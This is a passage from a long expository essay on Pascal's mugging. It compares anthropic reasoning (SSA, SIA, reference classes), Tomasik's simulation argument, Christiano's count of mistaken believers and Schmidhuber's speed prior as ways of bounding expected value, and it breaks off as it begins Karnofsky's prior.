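With SSA, the agent's chance of being the person who hears an offer is 1 in 10 in world A and 1 in a million in world B, so the odds that the offer is honest are 1 to 100,000. With SIA, the agent first favours world B by 100,000 to 1 because of its larger population. The same two chances then cancel that advantage, so the odds are even. In general, the two steps together weight each world by the number of people in it who have the agent's evidence, and here each world contains one.

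Now suppose liars also approach 1,000 of the people in world B. An agent using SIA counts 1,002 people who have heard an offer, one in world A and 1,001 in world B, and only one of those offers is honest. The extra victims hardly matter for an agent using SSA, because it already had strong reason to think it was in world A. The table also gives the results for a world B with a googol people.

| World B | Odds of honesty, SSA | Expected lives, SSA | Odds of honesty, SIA | Expected lives, SIA |
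|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million people, nobody deceived | 1 to 100,000 | 10 | 1 to 1 | 500,000 |
| A million people, 1,000 deceived | 1 to 101,000 | 10 | 1 to 1,001 | 1,000 |
| A googol people, nobody deceived | 1 to 10^99 | 10 | 1 to 1 | 5 × 10^99 |
| A googol people, one in 1,000 deceived | 1 to 10^99 | 10 | 1 to 10^97 | 1,000 |

Under SSA, the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number, whether or not there are other victims. Under SIA, this is true only if the number of victims grows with the population. If victims make up a fraction d of the people in world B, the expected number of lives saved can't exceed 1/d.

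A thousand lives for five dollars would still be a bargain, but the example favours the mugger by making his world as likely as the ordinary one. It also leaves out equally large worlds that contain only liars, which SIA favours just as strongly. Suppose an honest mugger's world has a prior q times that of an equally large world where liars approach a fraction d of the people. Paying then saves about q/d lives in expectation. If the story about an honest Matrix Lord adds 100 bits, and one person in a thousand meets a liar, q/d is about 8 × 10^-28. At $5,000 a life, the agent should pay only if q/d exceeds 0.001, the same condition that comparing whole policies for paying or refusing gave. The mugger can't escape this by insisting that his own world has no liars, because the other large worlds still do.

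### What each rule costs

SIA has a problem in very large worlds, which the two-world example does not show. A few extra bits can describe a world with vastly more people in the agent's position, so if the agent starts with a complexity prior and multiplies each world's weight by the number of such people, the weights grow without limit and cannot serve as probabilities. The ratio q/d is finite for any one size of world because of the mugger's victims, but an agent that sums over all sizes is dividing one infinite total by another.

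Even with finite numbers, SIA can make an agent absurdly confident. Mogensen discusses an example from Nick Bostrom in which physicists have two theories left, one implying a trillion trillion observers and the other a trillion times as many. They are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already favours the larger universe by a trillion to one.

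SSA has odd results of its own, which *The Doomsday Argument Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* explores through a series of thought experiments. Suppose the first two humans agree to have children only if a fair coin lands tails, and that tails would lead to a total population of 200 billion. Everyone who ever lives is one of the first two if the coin lands heads, but only one person in 100 billion is if it lands tails. Before the toss, a member of the couple who uses SSA should therefore favor heads at 100 billion to one. This is a leverage penalty, since tails would give the couple enormous influence, and it resembles the physicist's certainty that humanity will never exploit dark energy.

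The penalty also depends on the reference class. If the agent counts only people who have heard a mugger's offer, the original worlds A and B each have one member, so the chance of being that member is 1 in both and the penalty disappears. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, a preprint by Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), argues that the choice of class makes no difference to substantive conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question. The preprint is about life in the universe, and its method multiplies the probability that someone with exactly the reasoner's memories and circumstances exists by the probability of being that person, given the number of observers.

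The preprint's example is Alice, a woman born in Wales who knows nothing about the populations of Wales and the United States. A larger Welsh population makes it more likely that somebody exactly like Alice exists, while a larger combined population makes it less likely that a random draw picks her. The product of these two probabilities is proportional to the Welsh share of the combined population. If Alice began by treating every share as equally likely, her probability that Wales has more people rises from 1/2 to 3/4. Drawing her from the United Kingdom and North America instead changes the formula only by splitting the Welsh share of the larger total into the product of the British share and the Welsh share of Britain.

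The method gives the same answer as SSA when applied to the mugger. One person in ten hears an offer in world A and one in a million does in world B, so the odds are again 1 to 100,000. Alice's evidence bears directly on a share of people, not on their total number, but the mugger links the two by claiming that one person holds power over everyone else. The more people he claims there are, the smaller the share in his listener's position. The requirement that the class be large enough would also rule out a class made up only of people who have met muggers. But Brewer and colleagues support their claim about reference classes with intuitive arguments and leave the formal theory for later work, so they have not yet shown that the penalty is safe from this objection.

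They also describe an older alternative to SIA that might avoid its infinite weights, proposed by Radford Neal in 2006. Neal's reasoner uses only the fact that somebody with these exact memories exists. If each of N people has a tiny chance ε of matching, the probability of at least one match is 1 − (1 − ε)^N. This is close to Nε in a small world, so it favours larger populations much as SIA does, but it can never exceed 1. Once a world is big enough that a match is almost certain, making it bigger adds almost nothing to its weight. The weights therefore stay finite, although the agent still has to work out which of the matching people it is. Brewer and colleagues reject the rule because they think it still favours heavily populated universes too strongly when astronomers use it to estimate how common life is.

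*Against Self-Location* (2024) raises a more radical doubt by denying that rationality alone requires an agent to spread its belief evenly over the positions it might occupy. It draws on Bertrand's paradox, in which the probability that a random chord of a circle exceeds a certain length depends on how one picks the chord. Similarly, an agent that might be any of several people could give equal weight to each person, each moment of experience or each computer running a mind. If rationality doesn't determine which weighting to use, Hanson's count is still true, but neither it nor a count of the mugger's other victims obliges anyone to doubt that they hold the switch.

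### Doubting one's own importance

Mogensen applies SSA to stakes that many people take seriously. Suppose humanity will number 100 billion people in total if it soon goes extinct and 100 trillion if it survives. Suppose also that 10 billion people live through a dangerous period that decides whether it survives, and that nobody before or after them is as important, where a person's importance is the largest expected difference that any action open to them could make. These people are one in ten of all humans if humanity soon goes extinct and one in 10,000 if it survives. Someone who was 95 percent confident of a long future, and then learned that they were among the 10 billion, should lower that confidence to about 1.9 percent.

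Mogensen argues that SIA does not reverse this shift, even though it favours the larger population by 1,000 to one, because the agent's knowledge that "I am here now" already cancels that boost. Each person knows that exactly one person occupies this spot whichever future is coming, and a random human is 1,000 times less likely to be that person if there are 1,000 times as many humans. The agent discovers their importance only later, when SIA's boost can no longer offset the effect of that discovery.

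The numbers in the example do not support this. Mogensen also holds that knowing one's location in this way implies being among the first 100 billion humans, because that location must be occupied even if extinction comes soon. All 10 billion important people are among those first 100 billion on either hypothesis. Someone who already knows they are among the first 100 billion therefore has a one in ten chance of being important on either hypothesis, so learning that they are important gives them no further evidence about extinction. Under SIA, their confidence in a long future should stay at 95 percent.

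For those who do accept the shift, Mogensen suggests another way to avoid the prediction of doom: concluding that people today have much less influence over the long-run future than they appear to. It might be beyond anyone's power to change the risk of extinction even slightly, in which case living through the dangerous period would not make a person unusually important. Mogensen leans towards this answer but does not claim to know that it is right. The answer applies something like Hanson's penalty to the effectiveness of action rather than to the size of the future.

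The comparison changes if the long future contains many people who wrongly believe they live in the decisive period. Technologically advanced descendants might simulate their past in detail, and the simulated people would not know they were simulated.

### Tomasik's simulated Earths

In *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016), Brian Tomasik criticises the view that the short-term effects of our actions hardly matter beside their effects over billions of years. Without assuming a leverage penalty, he argues that in a universe large enough to contain vast numbers of people, vast numbers also face fake muggers, pranks and hallucinations, so the chance of really being able to help N people is roughly k/N for some constant k. He thinks the torn sky makes no difference, because a civilisation with enough computing power to produce one honest Matrix Lord could produce any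 number of dishonest ones.

The formula measures experience in units of one year of a typical human life, adjusted for how complex a mind is. It uses five quantities:

- E is the amount of experience on Earth in the next century or two.
- N is the average amount that a civilisation about to colonise space will later generate on its computers.
- T is how much more it matters to influence a unit of future experience, because that experience may be more intense and easier to control.
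- D is a discount for the difficulty of steering the distant future.
- F is the fraction of all that computed experience spent on detailed simulations of planets about to colonise space, including their animals.

To derive this, Tomasik assumes that most such simulations end soon, since a full simulated future would take too much computing power to run. He also assumes that civilisations simulate one another roughly in proportion to how common they are.

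1. For every E units of experience on a real planet at this stage, there are F × N units on simulated ones. The chance that an inhabitant is real is therefore E/(E + F × N).
2. Long-term work matters only if the inhabitant is real, and then has a value of N × T × D.
3. Short-term work helps the beings around the inhabitant in either case, and has a value of E.
4. Dividing the expected value of long-term work by that of short-term work gives T × D/(E/N + F).

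If F is zero, the ratio grows in proportion to N, so a large enough future outweighs any present concern. If F is above zero, the ratio can never exceed T × D/F, however large N is, because a bigger future also contains proportionally more simulated people who wrongly believe they can shape it.

In the web version of the paper, which the Center on Long-Term Risk last updated in 2018, Tomasik puts T at 10^4, D at 10^-3 and F at 10^-6, which makes long-term work about 10^7 times as valuable as short-term work. Without any simulations, the same T and D would give a ratio of 10^31 if E/N is 10^-30, his rough upper guess. Simulations therefore reduce the ratio by 24 orders of magnitude.

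All three estimates are guesses. For T, he imagines that 0.01 percent of future experience is 100 million times as intense as ours. D is 0.1, for the difficulty of knowing whether an action will help or harm, times 0.01, for the chance that later generations undo it. F could be close to 1 or below 10^-15. With his figures, T × D is 10, and since F is a fraction, the ratio can't fall below about 10. Short-term work would be more valuable only if T or D were much smaller. If future experience were no more intense or controllable than ours, T would be 1, and an F of one in a thousand would make the two kinds of work about equally valuable.

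Tomasik repeats the calculation without any random draw, following Armstrong (2011). *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* looks for the right decision directly instead of first assigning probabilities to being one observer or another. An agent then chooses for all its copies at once. Real and simulated copies all do the same short-term work, so each good deed happens many times, but only the real copies' long-term work has any effect. This gives the same ratio as before.

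The two calculations give different results when the agent is unsure whether such simulations exist. Suppose it thinks there is a 1 percent chance that they do. If it chooses for all its copies, this lowers the expected value of short-term work a hundredfold, and the ratio rises only from 10^7 to 10^9. In the first calculation, however, the agent is drawn from the people who think they live on Earth before space colonisation. Someone who reasons that way and is 99 percent confident that there are no simulations is at least 99 percent confident of being real, so the ratio returns to about 10^31. Tomasik acknowledges that the defence of long-term work might succeed for an agent that thinks of itself as a single copy, but he considers that the wrong way to think.

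Another objection is that a thousand identical copies of a life may matter no more than one, in which case repeating a good deed in a thousand simulations achieves no more than doing it once. Tomasik rejects this view, partly because Bostrom argues that it would mean nobody in an infinite universe could cause any pain or pleasure, since every possible experience already exists there. He worries more that some short-term work might defeat its own purpose. If he reduced the suffering of wild animals by reducing their numbers, each simulated Earth would take less computing power, and the simulators might use the spare power to run more Earths.

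### Whether the penalty and the simulations are connected

*Pascal's Muggle* claims that the leverage penalty hardly interacts with the simulation hypothesis. An agent that rejects the hypothesis can tell from looking around that it is an early human. An agent that accepts it might believe that experiences like its own occur 10^20 times in simulations for each time they occur in reality. Its expected influence is then 10^20 times smaller, but with 10^80 centuries of life at stake, it can still expect to affect 10^60 centuries. Yudkowsky argues that the penalty is therefore consistent with either belief.

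He sets aside whether having the experiences of an early human is itself evidence for the hypothesis. That question is hard to separate from the penalty if the penalty comes from SSA. Suppose the total amount of life is the same with or without the simulations. If the simulations exist, the experience of living on early Earth is about 10^20 times more common, so a random draw is 10^20 times more likely to produce it. An agent that began with odds of a million to one against the simulations would end with odds of 10^14 to one in their favour. The agent can avoid this conclusion by comparing itself only with people who believe they live on early Earth, but the leverage penalty requires a much wider class that includes everyone whose life might depend on those people.

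### What the mistaken believers pay

Paul Christiano made a related argument in a 2022 discussion of his theorems against unbounded value. He argued that people could come to believe that 3↑↑↑3 lives depend on a few pivotal events, by the same kind of reasoning that now leads some to believe it of 10^100 lives. In a universe that large, plausibly about 3↑↑↑3 people would reach this belief wrongly. Some would be wrong about the events, and others only about their own part in them. The chance of being the person who really matters may still dominate a decision, but the mistaken people make the same decision for the same reasons, and their combined losses are on the same scale as the benefit.

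Suppose that one person in a thousand becomes convinced that they can save all N people in the universe, and that each of them gives up a career in which they would have saved one life. Together they fail to save N/1,000 lives. The expected benefit is N lives multiplied by the probability that one of them is right and succeeds, so acting is worthwhile if that probability is above one in a thousand, however large N is. Any one believer's chance of being the right one is still tiny, but they do not need to raise it by a factor of N before acting. They need ordinary evidence that the present time is pivotal, and about ten bits might be enough.

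Christiano's argument allows for learning from evidence better than the leverage penalty does. The equations for dark energy could raise the physicist's probability that humanity's choices matter on a vast scale, even if we imagine other physicists making mistakes. The argument also gives a reason to refuse the mugger, as long as his story is so improbable that the cost of paying all the liars who tell it outweighs the expected benefit. Michael Vassar, whose paraphrase of Hanson had persuaded Yudkowsky, once said that a man who thinks he is Napoleon should act like Napoleon even if everyone else who thinks so is in a mental institution, because his actions matter a great deal if he is right. Under Christiano's accounting, the expected benefit must be reduced by the damage the patients would do by trying to command armies.

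The argument works only if the number of mistaken believers grows with the stakes. Christiano admits that this requires a necessary connection between moral value and agency, which he finds plausible but not obvious. A universe could contain 3↑↑↑3 contented beings who never wonder whether anything depends on them, and then few mistakes would offset the benefit. He also noted that if one decision can affect 3↑↑↑3 people, then 3↑↑↑3 people in ordinary situations can make similar decisions about what to eat for lunch, so everyday choices have equally large stakes. These comparisons hold the size of the universe fixed. He thinks that how much more to care about larger universes is a question about values, which a leverage penalty cannot plausibly answer, and he is inclined to think that value hardly depends on size once a universe is reasonably large.

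### The class of deluded people

Counting mistaken believers can also become an excuse for ignoring evidence. *Pascal's Muggle* considers someone who is told to regard themselves as an indistinguishable member of a large class of people with delusions of importance. They can attribute any evidence they find to further delusion, including evidence that this argument is mistaken. This is again the mistake of taking a tiny prior at face value and dismissing whatever could overcome it. Yudkowsky does not believe that everyone who can save the world is unable to tell themselves apart from cranks.

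This is a good objection to fixing the class in advance, but the class should shrink as evidence comes in. Suppose a million people wrongly believe they have a plan to prevent a catastrophe, and one other person believes it correctly. If a sound plan always passes a certain test and a deluded one passes it one time in a thousand, about 1,000 deluded people will remain after the test. A second, independent test that is equally strict will leave about one, so someone who has passed both has roughly an even chance of being right.

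Tomasik's simulated people are different because, by definition, they have the same experiences as the real ones, at least for a while. If a real person passes a test, so does every copy, and the ratio of real to simulated people doesn't change. People in this position aren't refusing to learn from the evidence, because no available evidence favours either answer. The same would be true of a listener whose mugger showed them the torn sky, if liars with the same powers staged it for a fixed share of all the people in the universe.

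## Speed priors, which penalise worlds that take long to compute

Hanson's penalty and the count of mistaken believers both depend on how an agent should reason about which person it is. A speed prior avoids that question because it depends only on the program that generates the world, which gets less weight the longer it is and the longer it takes to run. Simulating a googolplex people takes a great many steps even if few bits describe them, so a speed prior might make the mugger's story incredible without any assumption about observers. But researchers designed speed priors to predict data, not to resist muggers, and the published versions don't count some of the computing steps that the mugger's story requires.

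### Schmidhuber's search procedure

In *The Speed Prior* (2002), Jürgen Schmidhuber objected that Solomonoff's prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, which does not fit the ordinary idea of simplicity. He proposed judging data by the fastest way to compute them rather than the shortest. His earlier, longer report, *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, builds the prior from a procedure called FAST, which runs every possible program.

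FAST works in phases. In phase i it runs every program of up to i bits, and a program of l bits gets 2^(i − l) steps. In phase 20, for example, a 10-bit program gets 1,024 steps and a 20-bit program gets one. The next phase restarts every program with twice as many steps. A program of l bits that needs t steps to print some data therefore first succeeds in about phase l + log₂ t.

Each phase takes roughly twice as long as the one before, so Schmidhuber makes it half as probable. The prior probability S(x) of data x is a sum over all the phases. Phase i contributes 2^-i times the total of 2^-l for every program, of length l, whose output in that phase begins with x.

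A coin-tossing procedure gives the same prior. It tosses a coin until it lands heads and, if that takes i tosses, allows a computer 2^i steps. Whenever the computer needs another bit of its program, the procedure tosses the coin to choose the bit and halves the allowance. S(x) is essentially the chance that the output begins with x.

The phases also show why data that take long to compute are improbable. Data that no program has printed by the end of phase i can get weight only from later phases, whose weights add up to 2^-i. The first i phases take on the order of 2^i steps, so all the data that need more than n steps have a total probability of about 1/n.

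Schmidhuber treats this 1/n rule as a postulate and derives the prior from it. He argues that if some machine computes our universe, whoever runs it has limited resources and is less likely to run a computation the more resources it needs. In his Serious Science lecture *Speed Prior*, he compares this with the files on a personal computer, most of which take microseconds to compute, while a few take hours and very few take days. The comparison describes how people use computers fairly well, but it is weak evidence about how a computer that runs a universe would be used, if there is one.

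### A simpler weight and what it guarantees

*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) showed that Schmidhuber's prior counts a program's length twice. A program of length l that runs for t steps does not finish until phase l + log₂ t, which gives a factor of 2^-l/t. It gets a further factor of 2^-l within that phase, so its total weight is about 2^-2l/t. The paper's own variant drops the second factor, leaving a weight of 2^-l/t. A 100-bit program that runs for about a million (2^20) steps has a weight of 2^-100 under a complexity penalty, 2^-120 under the variant and about 2^-220 under Schmidhuber's prior. The 1/n rule still holds for the variant, because programs that take more than n steps contribute less than 2^-l/n each, and the 2^-l terms sum to at most 1.

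The paper's main result limits how much worse a predictor using the variant can do than one that uses the true probabilities of the random process generating the sequence. It applies when a program can estimate those probabilities in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the sequence's length. If each guess carries a loss between 0 and 1, the first predictor's expected loss over n guesses exceeds the second's by at most an amount on the order of √(n log n). If the process is deterministic and correct guesses carry no loss, the first predictor's total loss is only on the order of log n.

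Schmidhuber's prior has the same logarithmic guarantee for deterministic sequences. For random sequences, the proof gives only a bound proportional to n, which is trivial because no predictor can lose more than 1 per guess. Filan and colleagues suspect that the stronger result is false for his prior. The difficulty arises because the prior counts length twice.

Solomonoff's prior is uncomputable, but a machine can approximate either speed prior to any accuracy. For data of n bits, this takes exponential time for Schmidhuber's version and doubly exponential time for the variant. No method does it in polynomial time for all data. If one did, one could construct a sequence in which every bit is the one to which the approximation assigns the lower probability. That sequence would be quick to compute, so a predictor using the approximation should make only a logarithmic number of errors on it,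 but it would get every bit wrong.

Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, describes a version of AIXI that uses his speed prior in place of Solomonoff's prior. The prediction guarantees do not protect such an agent from a mugger, because they apply only when the loss from any single mistake is at most 1.

### When the expected payoff is finite

For an agent that counts lives without limit, a weight of 2^-l/t keeps the expected number of lives finite under two assumptions. One is that every program eventually stops and t covers its whole run. The other is that simulating N lives takes at least N steps, which seems safe because a life surely takes far more than one. A program containing N lives then contributes N × 2^-l/t to the expected number of lives, which is at most 2^-l because t is at least N. As in the proof for Yudkowsky's combined penalty, these contributions add up to at most 1. The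 two weights are also similar, because the length of a program that stops after a particular number of steps usually includes a description of that number, and his 2^-K(N)/N likewise penalises the length of a description of N.

The assumption about stopping is essential. In both papers the machines can run forever, and in the coin-tossing procedure a world ends when its allowance runs out. If a program adds one life per step and never stops by itself, the chance that it gets at least t steps is proportional to 1/t, so the expected number of lives is infinite, like the expected prize in the St Petersburg gamble. Schmidhuber notes that the expected running time of his procedure is infinite for the same reason. The 1/n rule by itself therefore leaves the agent with an infinite expectation. A 1/n² rule would make it finite, but establishing each doubling of the running time would then take two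 bits of evidence instead of one.

### The steps that the universe has already taken

Even when the sum converges, the limit of one life holds only before the agent has observed anything. An agent in the alley knows that its own universe has been running for a long time, and this knowledge makes the prior much weaker.

Schmidhuber cites an estimate that matter can perform no more than 10^51 operations per second per kilogram. The observable universe contains roughly 10^53 kilograms of ordinary matter and is 13.8 billion years old, so it can have performed at most about 10^122 operations. Suppose its program has taken the same number of steps, T.

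The ordinary world takes T steps to compute. The mugger's story adds k bits to the program for that world, and each of the N lives adds c steps, so his story's weight relative to the ordinary world's is 2^-k × T/(T + c × N). As long as c × N is much smaller than T, the last factor is close to 1 and the speed prior imposes almost no penalty. For larger promises, the expected number of lives saved levels off at 2^-k × T/c.

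If a life takes 10^25 steps, this limit is 2^-k × 10^97 lives. With a story of 100 bits, the agent can expect to save up to about 8 × 10^66 lives, so it pays. The combined penalty gave the same story an expected value of 8 × 10^-31 lives. With a story of 1,000 bits, the limit is about 10^-204 of a life, and the agent refuses. At $5,000 a life, the agent stops paying five dollars when the story is longer than about 332 bits.

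The speed prior therefore limits how much the mugger can gain by naming larger numbers, but the offer is unattractive only if his story is complex enough. The more computation the agent believes its own world has used, the more complex the story has to be.

### Lives computed after the data

These calculations count every step until the program stops, but the published priors do not penalise steps taken after the program has printed the data in question. In both papers, t is the number of steps up to that point.

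Suppose a program prints everything the agent has seen up to the moment of decision, checks whether the agent pays, and then simulates a googolplex lives that the agent will never see. If the first part takes 1,000 bits and 10^122 steps, the program has a weight of about 10^-301 × 10^-122 = 10^-423, however many lives it simulates afterwards. A googolplex multiplied by this weight is still practically a googolplex. A program that prints the same data but simulates no lives has almost the same weight, so the speed prior gives the agent no reason to favour that program.

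De Blanc's first theorem shows that the failure is general. The hypotheses in his proof can reproduce the known data in a predictable number of steps, so if a prior penalises only those steps, the hypotheses' probabilities still have the computable lower bound that the theorem requires.

The published priors offer some protection when the payoff is something the agent will observe. To predict future data y after data x, the agent compares the weights of programs that print x followed by y, and these weights are lower the more steps y takes to compute. Bostrom's mugger promises Pascal extra days of life, which Pascal would experience, so the prior penalises the steps needed to compute them. A mugger who promises to save strangers in another galaxy avoids this penalty if the program can compute their lives after it has printed all the agent's data. The order in which a machine computes two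 regions makes no difference to the people in either, so it is a poor reason to treat the two promises differently.

Counting the whole run closes the gap, but a program that never stops has an infinite running time and so gets a weight of zero. An agent with this prior is certain that the world will end, and no observation could change its mind. It also loses the guarantee that it will learn to predict well, since the true program may be one it has ruled out.

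### Value that grows faster than running time

The second assumption, that N lives take at least N steps, depends on what counts as a step. Schmidhuber adopts Konrad Zuse's suggestion that the universe runs on something like a cellular automaton, a grid of simple cells that all update at the same time. If one update of the whole grid counts as one step, a civilisation that expands at a constant speed fills a number of cells proportional to t³ after t steps. The number of lives it has contained by then can grow as t⁴. The penalty divides this by t, which leaves t³, so the expected total is infinite again.

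A Turing machine, the standard model of a computer in this field, must visit the cells one at a time, so it needs at least one step per cell. Whether a speed prior stops the mugging therefore depends on the kind of machine the prior assumes. The complexity penalty depends less on this choice, because changing the programming language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits.

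Some payoffs grow faster than the time needed to compute them, whatever the machine. If an agent values money without limit, a mugger can offer it a bank balance of 10^d dollars, which takes only about d steps to print as a 1 followed by d zeros. Even if the mugger's story takes 1,000 bits and a billion steps, an offer of 10^400 dollars has an expected value of more than 10^80 dollars. The same problem arises with a single moment of pleasure whose intensity is a number in the program. The speed prior therefore needs a limit on how much value each step can add, as the leverage penalty did for each node.

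### A chance of failure at every step

A proposal from the online discussion of the mugging makes long computations much less probable. It assumes that each step has a fixed 1/R chance of breaking the whole computation. A program of l bits that needs t steps then gets a weight of 2^-l × (1 − 1/R)^t. When R is large, the second factor is close to e^(-t/R), which is almost 1 while t is far below R and falls very fast once t exceeds R.

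With one life per step, a program contributes at most 2^-l × t × e^(-t/R). This is greatest at t = R, so the expected number of lives cannot exceed about 0.37 × R. Unlike the 1/t rule, the discount gives a finite total even when lives grow as t⁴ or when a program runs until it breaks down. The total is also easy to approximate, because programs that are very long or run for many multiples of R hardly affect it.

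The discount does worse on the other test. Under the 1/t rule, a world that runs for 1,000 × R steps is a thousand times less probable than an equally simple one that runs for R steps. Under the discount, it is about 10^434 times less probable. To avoid this rigidity, the proposal makes R depend on evidence, so the longer a computation runs without failing, the more reliable the agent should think it is.

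But if R can change, the agent has to consider many values of R from the start. "R is a googolplex" is a short hypothesis. If it takes 50 bits, it adds about 2^-50 × 0.37 × a googolplex to the limit on the expected number of lives. A short program that runs for about R steps comes close to that limit, so the mugger only has to add that the machine behind the universe is extremely reliable.

The table compares the rules, counting all the steps of programs that stop, and assuming that value grows in the way each column describes.

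| Weight of a program of l bits and t steps | One life per step | Lives grow as t⁴ | Value grows as 10^t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^-l | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |
| 2^-l/t | Finite | Infinite | Infinite |
| 2^-l × (1 − 1/R)^t, R known | Finite | Finite | Infinite |
| The same, with a complexity prior over R | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

### A universe that ends soon

Schmidhuber applies his prior to the whole history of the universe and predicts that the universe will not get many times older than it is now. Under this prior, the chance that it will last 2^n times as long as it has so far is at most about 2^-n. He allows an exception if the early history was much harder to compute than what follows.

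Astronomers expect the faintest stars to burn for around 10 trillion years, over 700 times the present age of the universe. The prior gives the universe at most about one chance in 700 of lasting until they burn out. Studying the stars more closely cannot improve these odds, because a program for the same physics prints the same observations whether it stops tomorrow or in 10 trillion years. The only useful evidence is that the universe continues to exist. Each time the universe doubles its age, the agent has been wrong to expect an early end, but the odds for the next doubling are the same.

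The speed prior leads the physicist with the dark-energy equations to roughly the same conclusion as the leverage penalty. She can accept the equations, which reproduce her telescope data quickly, but if her prior counts the steps needed to compute the future, she has to be practically certain that the future will not contain a googolplex people. This time her doubt does not depend on her own influence, and someone with no power over the future would have to share it. The speed prior therefore also works for the woman who overhears the mugger in the alley.

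The speed prior also doesn't penalise power over people who already exist. An engineer who learns that her switch protects all 8 billion people on Earth would need 33 bits of evidence to overcome the leverage penalty of 1/N. She needs none of these bits under the speed prior, because the program has to simulate those people whoever holds the switch.

### Galaxies as a painted backdrop

In his original post on the mugging, Yudkowsky considered penalising computations for the time and space they use. He called this a hack that solves the problem, but asked whether it was true, and whether he should think that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop because a backdrop takes less computation.

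The 1/t rule favours the backdrop, but a small amount of extra code would cancel the advantage. The observable universe contains about 2 × 10^28 times as much ordinary matter as the Earth. If running time is proportional to mass, simulating only the Earth would make the program faster by that factor, which raises its weight by about 94 bits. The program would then have to draw everything else in the sky, and it would lose the advantage if the code for this took more than 94 bits, which is less than twelve letters of text. Schmidhuber's version counts length twice, so the limit there is only 47 bits.

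A convincing backdrop would need far more than that. It would have to reproduce galaxies' spectra, the way galaxies bend light from objects behind them, and their exploding stars. The laws of physics that the program already uses for the Earth produce all of this without further code. As telescopes improve, the instructions for painting the backdrop have to get longer but the laws don't, so evidence can refute the backdrop in this case.

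A program can leave out space that nobody will ever see without having to fake any observations. Most cosmologists think that the universe extends beyond the part we can observe, perhaps without end. A rule that stops the simulation at the edge of the visible region might take a few dozen bits, and it saves more time the more it leaves out. If the unseen part is a googol times as large as the visible part, leaving it out raises the program's weight by 332 bits. An agent that counts the computing time of the whole run will therefore conclude that the unseen part is small or does not exist, and it can never receive evidence against this.

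### Random decay and quantum computers

Schmidhuber also makes a prediction about neutron decay. A neutron outside an atomic nucleus decays after some minutes, and physicists treat the exact moment as random. An endless sequence of truly random events has no finite program, so Schmidhuber predicts that the decay times come from a short, fast pseudorandom generator, a program whose output looks random but is not, like the digits of π. He suggests looking for patterns that link widely separated particles, and thinks evidence may be lacking partly because nobody has searched systematically. He concedes that a discovery could confirm the prediction but no search of a fixed length could refute it.

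A reader in the mailing-list thread *Re: on formally describable universes and measures* (2000) traced the prediction to a flaw in the prior. Most priors of this family give a patternless string of n bits a probability of about 2^-n, but Schmidhuber's gives it about 2^-2n. The reader saw no reason to make random strings so much less likely than they have to be. Schmidhuber replied that even the most permissive priors give vanishing probability to truly random universes, and that his adds only the requirement that the generator be fast. The later work partly supports the reader. The variant that counts length once has been proved to predict random sequences well, so an agent that uses it loses little by treating neutron decay as random.

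The easiest prediction to test concerns quantum computers. These machines use qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1, and an ordinary computer needs about 2^n numbers to track n of them exactly. In 2003, Schmidhuber predicted that large-scale quantum computation "will not work well" because it would require exponentially growing resources. In the lecture, he predicts more specifically that machines for simulating quantum systems may work nicely, but that universal quantum computers able to break cryptographic codes will not.

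Most progress since then has been of the kind he allows. At the end of 2024, Google reported that errors on its 105-qubit Willow chip became rarer when it used more qubits to correct them, which large machines will depend on. In October 2025 it reported that the chip had run a calculation about a quantum system roughly 13,000 times faster than a leading supercomputer could, by its own estimate. Neither result involves code-breaking. Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, estimated in 2025 that breaking a standard 2,048-bit key would take just under a million noisy qubits, more than 9,000 times as many as Willow has.

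A quantum computer that broke such a key would refute Schmidhuber's forecast but would hardly count against his prior, because the steps needed to break the key are simply added to the steps needed to compute the rest of the universe. With the best known methods, an ordinary computer needs roughly 2^112, or 5 × 10^33, steps to break the key, which is a negligible addition if the universe has already taken 10^122. The prior gives a strong reason to expect failure only when imitating the quantum computer would take more steps than the universe has taken so far. That would require about 400 perfect qubits and a problem with no shortcut, unless our universe takes far fewer than 10^122 steps to compute.

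Ordinary matter is a bigger problem for the prior than any quantum computer. As far as anyone knows, an exact simulation of n interacting quantum particles on an ordinary computer can take about 2^n steps, which lowers a program's weight by n bits. This is about 10^25 bits for a glass of water and about 10^80 for the observable universe. No laboratory could provide that much evidence, so the agent has to believe that the world is computed by some faster method that physicists have not found. If it instead accepted that simulating quantum mechanics takes the full 2^n steps, T would be about 2 to the power of 10^80. The limit of 2^-k × T/c would then be so high that the mugger could win with any story of reasonable length.

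*Efficient Induction*, a post about priors over hypotheses that are quick to compute, has the same difficulty. Its first proposal used ordinary circuits and was "almost certainly false", because probabilities in the real world are quantum. The suggested remedy is quantum circuits. On a quantum machine, the computation needed to simulate n particles grows roughly in proportion to n, and the estimate of 10^122 steps for the universe becomes reasonable again.

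This lets the agent believe its physics textbooks, but it chose the new machine because of what it had learned about the world. If it is willing to do that once, it has to consider that other machines may be even faster. The mugger, who claims to come from outside the Matrix, can say that the computers there simulate a googolplex lives in a single step.

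## Karnofsky's prior drawn from ordinary experience

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a prior based on people's rough idea of how much good actions usually do. He thinks they should use it to correct any estimate of how much good an action would do. This prior requires neither a count of observers nor a theory of how the universe is computed. His argument, in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), is mainly about donors who rank charities by rough calculations, but he also applies it to Pascal's mugging.

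Suppose a man can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but makes a wild guess that $1,000 would save two lives if he gave it to medical research. If he takes the guess literally, he should let the child drown. Karnofsky agrees that the man should maximise expected value, but argues that the guess is only a noisy measurement, which the man should combine with what he already knew to estimate the expected value.

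Karnofsky's model for this was the beer-rating website BeerAdvocate, which in 2011 treated every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars. Three five-star reviews therefore gave a beer a score of only 3.97, while a hundred gave it 4.88.

### The formula

An estimate of a charity's value has no review count, so Karnofsky uses the size of its likely error instead. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the math at GiveWell's request. He assumed that both the prior and the error follow a normal distribution, the bell curve in which about two-thirds of values lie within one standard deviation of the mean. The variance is the square of the standard deviation.

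1. Before seeing any estimate, the agent's prior for the value of an action has a mean of 0 and a variance of σ².
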